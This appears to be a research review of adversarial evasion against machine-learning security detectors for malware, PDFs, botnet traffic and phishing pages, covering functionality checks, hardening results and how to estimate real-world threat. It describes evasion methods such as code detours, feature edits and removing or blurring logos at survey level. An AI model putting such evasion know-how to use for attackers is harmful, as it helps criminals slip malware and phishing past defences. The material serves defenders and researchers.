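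Published failure rates vary widely, even for similar edits. *MAB-Malware* (2020) tested an earlier tool for altering Windows programs and found that after a single edit, more than 60% of the files would not run or behaved differently. *MAB-Malware* reimplemented most of the same edits more carefully, and fewer than 4% of files then changed their behaviour. An evasion rate from the earlier tool could therefore be far too high because of how the tool implements its edits, even if the idea behind the attack is sound.

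If each edit independently broke 4% of files, an attack that made ten edits would leave about $0.96^{10} \approx 66\%$ of them working. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) checks each type of edit separately, on harmless programs, before the attack begins. This makes faulty edits easier to find, but it can miss damage that occurs only when edits are combined or applied to malware.

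Some malicious apps fail functionality tests for reasons unrelated to the attack. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), 90% of the malicious Android apps passed a functionality test before they were altered, and more than 80% still passed after three of the attacks. Without the 90% figure, a reader might blame the alterations for nearly 20% of apps failing, when about half of those failures could have occurred anyway.

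*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) concluded that most attacks still failed to preserve function, and called it unrealistic to run every altered file in a sandbox. The second claim seems too pessimistic for experiments of moderate size, since Xu and colleagues' desktop computer tested about 1,000 files an hour. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) had already checked 18,000 altered programs and found that all of them made the same requests to the operating system as the originals, in the same order and with the same results, apart from requests that the attack had added. In a separate sandbox test, an altered copy of the WannaCry ransomware still encrypted files, which is direct evidence of harm.

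### Hardening on convenient edits

The usual way to harden a detector is to attack it, add the evasive inputs to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrain it. The designer repeats this until the attack produces no new evasions or time runs out. This takes many evasive inputs, so designers may edit feature lists instead of building and running thousands of files.

Tong and colleagues tested whether hardening PDF detectors with feature edits, which takes less computation, protects them against real files. They hardened detectors with feature edits and, separately, with Xu and colleagues' attack, then ran that attack against both versions. Robustness here is the share of 100 malicious PDFs for which the attack found no working evasion. Tong and colleagues use "SL2013" for the detector that Xu and colleagues called Hidost, and "Hidost" for a later version with 961 features instead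 of 6,087.

| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on feature edits | Hardened on feature edits, conserved features fixed | Hardened on real altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Hardening with feature edits worked well for PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. It worked much less well for SL2013 and Hidost, which record whether particular paths exist in the file's internal structure. A designer who tested those two only against more feature edits could have overestimated their protection against real malicious files.

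The last row of the table shows that reducing PDFRate's features from numbers to yes-or-no values made it completely resistant to this attack without any hardening. Tong and colleagues had not expected this result, which shows that the choice of features can matter more than the training method.

### Conserved features

The fourth column of the table shows the effect of one added rule. Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function. If a PDF attacks through a script that runs when the file opens, the path to that script is likely to be conserved. The name of the file's author is not conserved, because changing it doesn't affect the attack.

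Their feature-space attack looks for a list $x$ that scores as harmless without moving too far from the original list $x_0$:

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = x_{0,i} \text{ for every } i \in S$$

Here $f$ is the maliciousness score, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changes, and $S$ is the set of conserved features. The ordinary version of the attack leaves out the condition after "subject to".

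Suppose a toy detector records only whether a PDF has an automatic script and whether it names an author. A malicious file has the script and no author. The ordinary attack may evade detection by switching off the script feature, which produces the record of a harmless file. Hardening then trains the detector to classify that harmless record as malicious and to treat the script as a poor indicator of malware. If the script feature is held fixed, the attack has to add an author instead, which a real attacker could also do.

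The conserved sets were small, with 8 features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Holding these features fixed closed about three quarters of the gap between the two kinds of hardening for SL2013, and all of it for Hidost. It also reduced how much hardening hurt ordinary detection at low false-alarm rates. This was the main benefit for PDFRate, which already resisted the attack.

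A designer cannot find these features just by choosing the ones that best separate malicious files from harmless ones. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose 8 features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved. Many features that separate the files well reflect habits that attackers could easily change, such as not naming an author.

Using the conserved features alone is not enough either. A version of SL2013 with only its 8 conserved features resisted Xu and colleagues' attack completely, but at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of unaltered malicious ones.

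It is unclear how accurate the set of conserved features has to be. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features related to scripts, which an expert would probably choose, SL2013's robustness rose to 100%, better than with the full set, but Hidost's fell to 53%, worse than with no fixed features. They also defined conserved features only for yes-or-no values, while many traffic features are quantities. An attack may need a packet count to stay above some level without needing an exact number.

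### When cheap examples are enough

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked the same question about text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For each, they hardened a classifier on unrealistic examples and measured its robust accuracy against an attack they considered realistic. They hardened a second copy on the realistic attack for comparison.

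The text classifiers covered film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. The unrealistic attack misspelt words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, which follows rules about how traffic features depend on one another. For malware, it was AIMED, which alters Windows programs and runs them in a sandbox. The unrealistic attack for both was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard image attack that repeatedly adjusts the features in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

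Generating a realistic malware example with AIMED took 45.3 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long as the 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one with PGD. The difference was much smaller for botnets, at 0.95 seconds against 0.12.

| Task | Robust accuracy before hardening | After hardening on unrealistic examples | After hardening on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
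| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4% to 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples, which are easy to generate, protected the botnet detectors completely, helped the text classifiers a little and gave the malware detector no useful protection. Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. That conclusion goes further than a fourfold increase can justify, but it is a sensible warning against generating them in large numbers.

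The malware row covers three methods that produce feature records instead of real files. One of them, MoEvA2, obeys rules about program features, such as that the number of imported functions a record lists cannot exceed its total count of imports. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the researchers' rules, while none of PGD's did. But hardening with MoEvA2's examples gave no added protection, leaving robust accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below its level before hardening. Each example also took 36 seconds to generate, nearly as long as building a real file with AIMED.

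The botnet result is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because nobody tested the hardened detectors on a working botnet. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors, so they used FENCE, which edits features and sends no traffic. They argue that FENCE's design ensures the edited features can always be turned back into traffic, but they did not do this. The experiment therefore shows only that hardening on one kind of feature edit can protect against another.

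The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. It scored 63.5% at separating botnet traffic from normal traffic, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, so its perfect robust accuracy is weak evidence that hardening works. The Neris detector scored 97.5%, which makes it a better test.

### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks move an example. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For size, they use a ratio that they call aggressiveness:

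$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

The numerator is the distance from the original example $x$ to the altered one $\hat{x}$. The denominator is the distance from $x$ to the nearest real example that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker wants to imitate.

| Task | Similarity in direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
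|---|---|---|---|
| Text, two datasets | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 |

In the botnet and text cases, the unrealistic attacks pushed examples in nearly the same direction as the realistic ones. On the Neris data, the feature that both botnet attacks changed most was the number of bytes sent from a port that web traffic commonly uses. A detector that learned to resist one attack's changes to that feature would also resist the other's. The malware attacks pushed examples in quite different directions, and AIMED moved its examples much further.

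The evidence for direction is better than the evidence for size. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the two botnet attacks as similarly aggressive, but FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD on two of the three botnets, and hardening on PGD still worked. The average for AIMED may also depend on a few extreme cases. The paper's table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is only 0.02, so the 629 appears to belong to AIMED.

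PGD's failure on malware may also come partly from a weaker training procedure. The botnet detectors were neural networks, and PGD attacked them directly throughout training. The malware detector was a random forest, which PGD cannot attack directly, so the researchers generated the examples on a separate neural network and retrained the forest on them once.

Still, Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation fits the PDF results. Holding conserved features constant steers edits that take little compute towards changes a real attacker would make, whereas MoEvA2's rules only exclude some impossible changes.

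### Hardening on altered programs

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues hardened a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. They used three attacks designed to preserve a program's function. Displacement moves pieces of code, in-place replacement substitutes equivalent instructions, and the Kreuk attack adds bytes that never run.

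The main obstacle was the time needed to generate training examples. At the speed of earlier work, making enough in-place replacement examples for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years on a single machine. Lucas and colleagues stopped each attack after a few rounds, made the software faster, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. These changes cut the time for a pass to between one and ten days.

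Attack success fell from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place replacement and from 84% to 30% for the Kreuk attack when each hardened detector was tested against the attack it had trained on. The attacker had full knowledge of the hardened detector and ran each attack for up to 200 rounds, so these attacks were considerably stronger than the versions used in training.

Lucas and colleagues also trained the detector on programs with random edits of the same kinds, which preserve function just as well but were not chosen to fool it. Training on random displacement reduced the attack's success only from 90% to 78%, while training on edits chosen to evade the detector reduced it to 13%. To harden the detector, the training examples therefore had to exploit its weaknesses as well as preserve function.

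Training on broken examples sometimes made detectors more robust. A method called Greedy training changes the bytes that most influence the detector's decision, ignoring whether the program will still run. It gave some robustness against all three attacks. A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes the method as promising but far less effective. Greedy training is consistent with the botnet result, in that impossible inputs can help in training if they expose the same weakness as real attacks.

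### Attacks absent from training

A high score against the attack used in training may mean only that the detector has learned to recognise that attack. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* avoids this ambiguity by defining robustness relative to a stated set of changes to a program. Hardening does not guarantee robustness to any such set, so the designer has to test the detector against attacks that were not used in training.

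Tong and colleagues tested hardened PDF detectors against five more attacks. The detectors they had hardened on Xu and colleagues' working files often failed. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, their robustness was 0% in most cases. Detectors hardened on feature edits that left the conserved features unchanged scored 100%.

Hardening on real files did worse here than hardening on edited lists, which appears to reverse the earlier result, but the 0% is weaker evidence about real attackers than the original sandbox tests were because MalGAN did not produce any PDFs. Tong and colleagues count it as realisable because it only adds features, and they reason that an attacker could add the matching objects to a file.

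Better evidence comes from reverse mimicry, an attack that puts malicious code into harmless PDFs. The researchers used 376 such files that had shown malicious behaviour in a sandbox. Again, most detectors hardened on Xu and colleagues' attack did badly. The ones hardened with conserved features generally did better, though this attack hid the script from some of the features that SL2013 and Hidost use. Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors of this type may be inherently difficult to harden.

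One of the five attacks exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software reads files, which let it disguise the conserved features. A detector that used only those features caught none of the disguised files. The version hardened while holding those features fixed still resisted the attack 98% of the time, because it had also learned to use many other features.

Lucas and colleagues found that hardening a detector against one attack on Windows programs could reduce the success of another by up to 65%. A detector trained on all three attacks came close to the best result for each, but this doesn't show how well it would resist a new attack. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports that its detector went from outright vulnerable to fully robust after hardening on problem-space changes, whereas hardening on feature edits showed "little potential" against attackers who make problem-space changes.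 This further supports training on realistic changes when the attacker will use the same ones.

The most recent test is less encouraging. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that its operators update every month as Windows malware changes. The detector converts each program into an image, which it then classifies. The researchers hardened it on either PGD edits to the image or programs altered by MalGuise, which adds detours through instructions that have no effect, so the program still works as before. They then tested every version against both attacks.

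| Hardened on | PGD success, small edits | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD edits to older and recent malware | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise versions of recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise versions of older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Hardening a detector against either PGD or MalGuise did not protect it against the other attack. The PGD-hardened detector's failure matters more in practice because MalGuise alters real programs. The MalGuise-hardened detector's failure shows that it still has weaknesses, but PGD changes the image without building a program that would produce it, so no one has shown that an attacker could exploit those weaknesses.

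The lowest MalGuise success rate in the table is also misleading. The detector with that rate missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware, so most attackers would not need to alter theirs. If each version's success rate held for all the malware it detects, the unhardened detector would catch about 61% of samples both before and after MalGuise altered them, compared with 66% for the version in the third row and only 30% for the version in the fourth.

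That estimate is rough, because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on malware that all nine versions of the detector in their study caught. This made the comparison fair but limited it to the most easily detected samples, as few as 54 in one month's test. The original 12.9% also varied from month to month, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

Li and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if either a PGD-hardened detector or a MalGuise-hardened one flags a program, but they have not tested the combination. MalGuise is also the only attack they tried that alters real programs. Lucas and colleagues' results suggest that hardening on MalGuise might help against some other attacks of this kind, most likely those that change programs in similar ways.

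## Estimating the threat from evasion results

Hardening a detector often makes it worse at ordinary detection, so whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how many attackers would otherwise evade the detector. A laboratory success rate does not measure that number. Wagner and Soto cautioned in 2002 that their experiment showed that a risk existed but not how large it was, and the same is true of most evasion results since.

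### Existence, cost and use

To estimate a threat, a defender needs to know whether an evasion exists, what it costs a given attacker, and how often attackers use it. Suppose phishers put up 10,000 pages in a month and a detector misses 5% of ordinary ones. Researchers then find an edit that gets every page they try past the detector, an evasion rate of 100%. If a share $u$ of the phishers' pages use this edit, the number of pages the detector misses is

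$$10{,}000 \times [u + 0.05(1 - u)]$$

If no pages use the edit, the detector misses 500 pages. It misses about 510 if 10 pages use the edit, and 2,400 if 2,000 do. The laboratory evasion rate is 100% in all three cases.

Cost partly determines how many phishers will use the edit. If a page earns its owner 50 dollars when it gets past the detector and nothing otherwise, an ordinary page earns 2.50 dollars on average and an edited one earns 50, so the edit is worth up to 47.50 dollars per page. A phisher who can reuse it on a thousand pages could spend up to 47,500 dollars finding it, while one with a single page could not justify an afternoon's work. The minimal evasion cost that Allagan and colleagues calculated covers the price of an edit, but not the extra income a phisher would weigh against it.

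### What phishers did to a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Attacks such as PGD rely on gradients, which measure how a classifier's score responds to a small change in each part of the input. The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. This is weak evidence that evasion is rare, because victims cannot report an evasion they never noticed.

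They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers and sends pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 that involved the 40 most commonly imitated sites. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector. The others they checked had confused the detector in other ways, for instance because a company had a new logo.

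Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped part of the image, 16 left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Some pages did more than one of these. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues plausibly conclude that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but their sample could easily have missed attackers who use more elaborate ones, because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. If a phisher had optimised a page well, the detector would have confidently classified it as harmless, and the page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also admit that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. On their conference poster, they joke that "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients" and that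 nobody can prove it yet.

It is equally hard to tell what the phishers were trying to evade. A blurred logo might be aimed at a learned detector or at an older filter that reads text in images, or it might just be a bad copy. People who cite this kind of work also tend to overstate its counts. Draganovic and colleagues mention a security company with over 9,000 "evasions" in a month. These appear to be the same 9,174 pages, although only about 2% of the pages the researchers reviewed looked deliberately altered.

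### A larger collection of real pages

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from published research on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. PhishIntention raised no false alarms on 2,500 legitimate pages but missed 47% of the phishing pages. Phishpedia missed 30% but flagged 16% of the legitimate pages. A phisher facing PhishIntention would therefore have had a nearly even chance of getting through without studying the detector.

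The researchers reviewed 6,000 of the missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, 24% to 65% of the missed pages showed a logo that looked much like the genuine one. The other missed pages had visible differences, such as a missing logo, new colours or added text. For three of these detectors, 10% to 19% of the missed pages involved an outdated logo.

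Ji and colleagues describe these differences as strategies for evasion, but they ran the detectors themselves, after the phishers had made the pages. A phisher with an old logo may have copied an old page. The researchers also suggest that some phishers may have tuned their logos, because many lookalikes scored just below the detection threshold. This is weak evidence of tuning, because every page that a detector misses is on the wrong side of its threshold, and for one detector the "just below" range ran from zero to the threshold.

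The controlled test is more informative about how much effort evasion takes. It used pages from 110 real brands, with lookalike web addresses and logos altered in various ways. One set of alterations consisted of small pixel changes computed by standard attacks from image research.

| Logo on the page | Detected by PhishIntention | Detected by Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9% | 67.7% |
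| Computed pixel changes | 21.0% | 58.7% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Removing the logo, which takes no knowledge of the detector, hurt detection far more than the computed changes did. The comparison may slightly understate what computed changes can do, since every detector faced the same altered logos and an attack computed for Phishpedia alone might have done better. A page with no logo may also deceive fewer people, but some phishers evidently accept that, as 13 of the 100 pages in the earlier study had none.

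### Queries, working days and other layers

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries. Apruzzese and colleagues checked this measure against a 2021 competition, in which contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. The detectors returned a score for every page submitted. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

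The winners needed the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and finished on the last day. A solo entrant used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners therefore spent up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the solo entrant, though they spent some of that time waiting to see how the others did. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated its search and may have done the least work of all. Which method is easiest for a real attacker depends on whether the detector tolerates thousands of attempts.

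In an online discussion that the paper quotes, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that an attacker's main effort goes into building a tool that produces many different attacks, not into the optimisation. He said the attacks must have no obvious feature in common because defenders can block anything they all share.

A real attacker also has to get past more than one classifier. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers:

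- Automation: is a program performing this action?
- Access: did the account get permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
- Activity: does the account behave like a normal user's, for example in how fast it acts?
- Application: is the content itself forbidden?

Most research on evading spam detectors covers only the last layer of defence. When Facebook blocks a spammer, the spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the first layer is designed to stop the rapid repeated queries that many published attacks need. In the phishing example, if other defences stop nine pages in ten whether or not they contain the edit, the edit's value falls from $47.50 to $4.75.

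Extra layers do not guarantee that much protection. The commercial phishing detector also had several components, yet phishers confused it by blurring logos. But an evasion rate for a single classifier estimates at most one step in evading a whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only 20% experimented on real systems. Only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

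*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that defenders can largely reduce the risk with existing techniques outside machine learning. It also examined well-known "real-world" attacks on learned models and found that academics had carried out many of them with no malicious purpose. These attacks are good evidence that a deployed product can be evaded, but they show little about how often criminals do this.

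### Detectors that use rules

An evasion rate for a learned detector means little unless it is compared with the rate for ordinary rules, which attackers also evade. A blocklist of known phishing addresses raises almost no false alarms, but Draganovic and colleagues point out that it is useless against a new site. Fixed signatures similarly fail against rewritten attacks. If the rules are public, an attacker can read what they match and make a small change to avoid it, without querying the detector or searching for a change that works.

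Learned and rule-based detectors can both be evaded, so the existence of an evasion doesn't establish which is better. A learned detector that an expert can evade in 12 days may still be much better than a blocklist that anyone can evade by registering a new address. But if blurring a logo is enough to defeat a learned detector, it may be worse than the rules it replaces. Researchers could settle this by giving the same attacker equal time to evade each detector with the same malicious samples.

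### Which assumptions match real systems

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders can do with their systems. For 4.1% of the systems, outsiders had the model and could submit inputs to it, as full-knowledge attacks typically assume. The assumptions behind query-only attacks held for 34.6%, and 48.1% of respondents said outsiders could not query their model.

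Grosse and colleagues also compared respondents' query limits with the number of queries required by 11 published query-only attacks. Eight of the attacks required between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of those who allowed queries permitted either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries. The 4.8% figure exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that requires 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents allowed more.

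Only 13.7% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies, so these percentages may not apply well to detectors. An attacker can buy some malware scanners and test files on them at home, but outsiders can't directly see the output of a network detector inside a company. The percentages also leave out attackers who train a substitute model and never query the real one.

For network detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical because outsiders have neither the model nor a way to query it, and considers simple changes made blindly the practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) took a similar view. If they are right, the most relevant laboratory figure is the success rate of blind changes. In the *SpacePhish* experiments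 on phishing, that rate was often low and sometimes negative.

Surveys of how worried practitioners are provide weaker evidence about the threat. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. They surveyed only 12 people, so this finding is tentative. But if concern depends on professional background, low concern is poor evidence that attacks are rare.

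### The case for assuming a capable attacker

Testing against an attacker who knows the detector is worthwhile even if few such attackers exist today. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as a research practice and acknowledge that nobody can rule out powerful attackers turning to learned models. Attackers have little reason to study a detector that already misses half their phishing pages. If a better detector starts blocking nearly all of them, evading it becomes more profitable, and a rare technique may become routine. Once one person has developed the technique, others may be able to buy or copy it without repeating the difficult work.

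An attacker does not need gradients to search effectively. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the best and repeat. Gradients mainly reduce the number of attempts by showing which changes are most promising. The absence of gradient attacks in the wild is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe from automated search.

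These arguments justify testing against a capable attacker more clearly than they justify hardening. Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary attacks and no evasive ones, and hardening changes this to 90% of ordinary attacks and 80% of evasive ones. If a share $u$ of attacks are evasive, the two versions catch the same number when

$$0.95(1 - u) = 0.90(1 - u) + 0.80u$$

This gives $u \approx 0.06$. When $u$ is below 6%, the hardened detector lets more attacks through than the original, so deploying it now would be a mistake unless evasive attacks did much more damage than the others. The defender would still want it ready, since $u$ could pass 6% quickly once somebody shared an evasion tool.

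### Whether AI has lowered the cost

In the 2021 competition, the top teams relied on expert knowledge of web pages and days of work. An AI agent that can edit a page, test it and learn from the result could plausibly replace much of that labour. It would help less against a detector that gives no score or blocks repeated attempts, because the agent, like a person, needs that feedback. The difficulty of evasion would then depend more on access to the detector and less on skill.

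Tests of AI hacking ability don't settle how far this has gone. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of 168 dollars for the newer model. The result is strong evidence that breaking into networks has become cheap. But it does not measure stealth, because the network had no active defenders and an attack that set off every alarm would have succeeded just as well.

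The two collections of phishing pages end in July 2022 and July 2023, too early to be useful here. In newer reports of phishers using AI, the phisher may have used a language model to write a more persuasive message, to vary the wording so that a filter doesn't recognise it, or to search for a page that a learned detector misses. Only the search resembles the laboratory attacks, and the finished message may look the same in all three cases. A report of AI-written phishing therefore doesn't show that anyone is attacking learned detectors unless there is also evidence of the search, such as a long series of slightly different pages from one source.

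### What a report must state

An evasion rate can inform a threat estimate only if the report states what the attacker knew and had access to. The label "black-box" is too vague, since Apruzzese and colleagues found papers that used it for attackers with no knowledge of the model and for attackers who had the victim's exact training data. Access includes the evidence the detector relies on as well as the model. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of host-based detection, audited 38 papers on provenance-graph detectors and found that 28 assumed the recorded evidence was reliable or left tampering out of scope. None specified which conclusions would still hold if an intruder deleted, delayed or forged records. A robustness result from such a paper does not apply to an intruder who controls the logs.

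The report should also give the number of queries for each successful evasion, what the detector returned each time, and how many hours of skilled work the attack took, including failed attempts and time spent writing software. It should list the effort needed for the first evasion separately from the effort needed to repeat it. It should also describe which other defences were running and what harm the altered attack caused.

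Suppose a report states that an outsider who saw only whether a page was blocked got 70% of pages past a detector, with at most 50 queries per page and two days of preparation. A second filter stopped half of those pages, and a third of the people who saw the remaining ones entered a password. The chance that an attempted page gets through and deceives a given viewer is then

$$0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.33 \approx 0.12$$

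A defender could compare that 12% with the figure for unaltered pages, and compare the two days and 50 queries with the time and queries available to local phishers. The number of victims would still depend on how many phishers try, which the defender has to estimate from incidents rather than from experiments on the detector.
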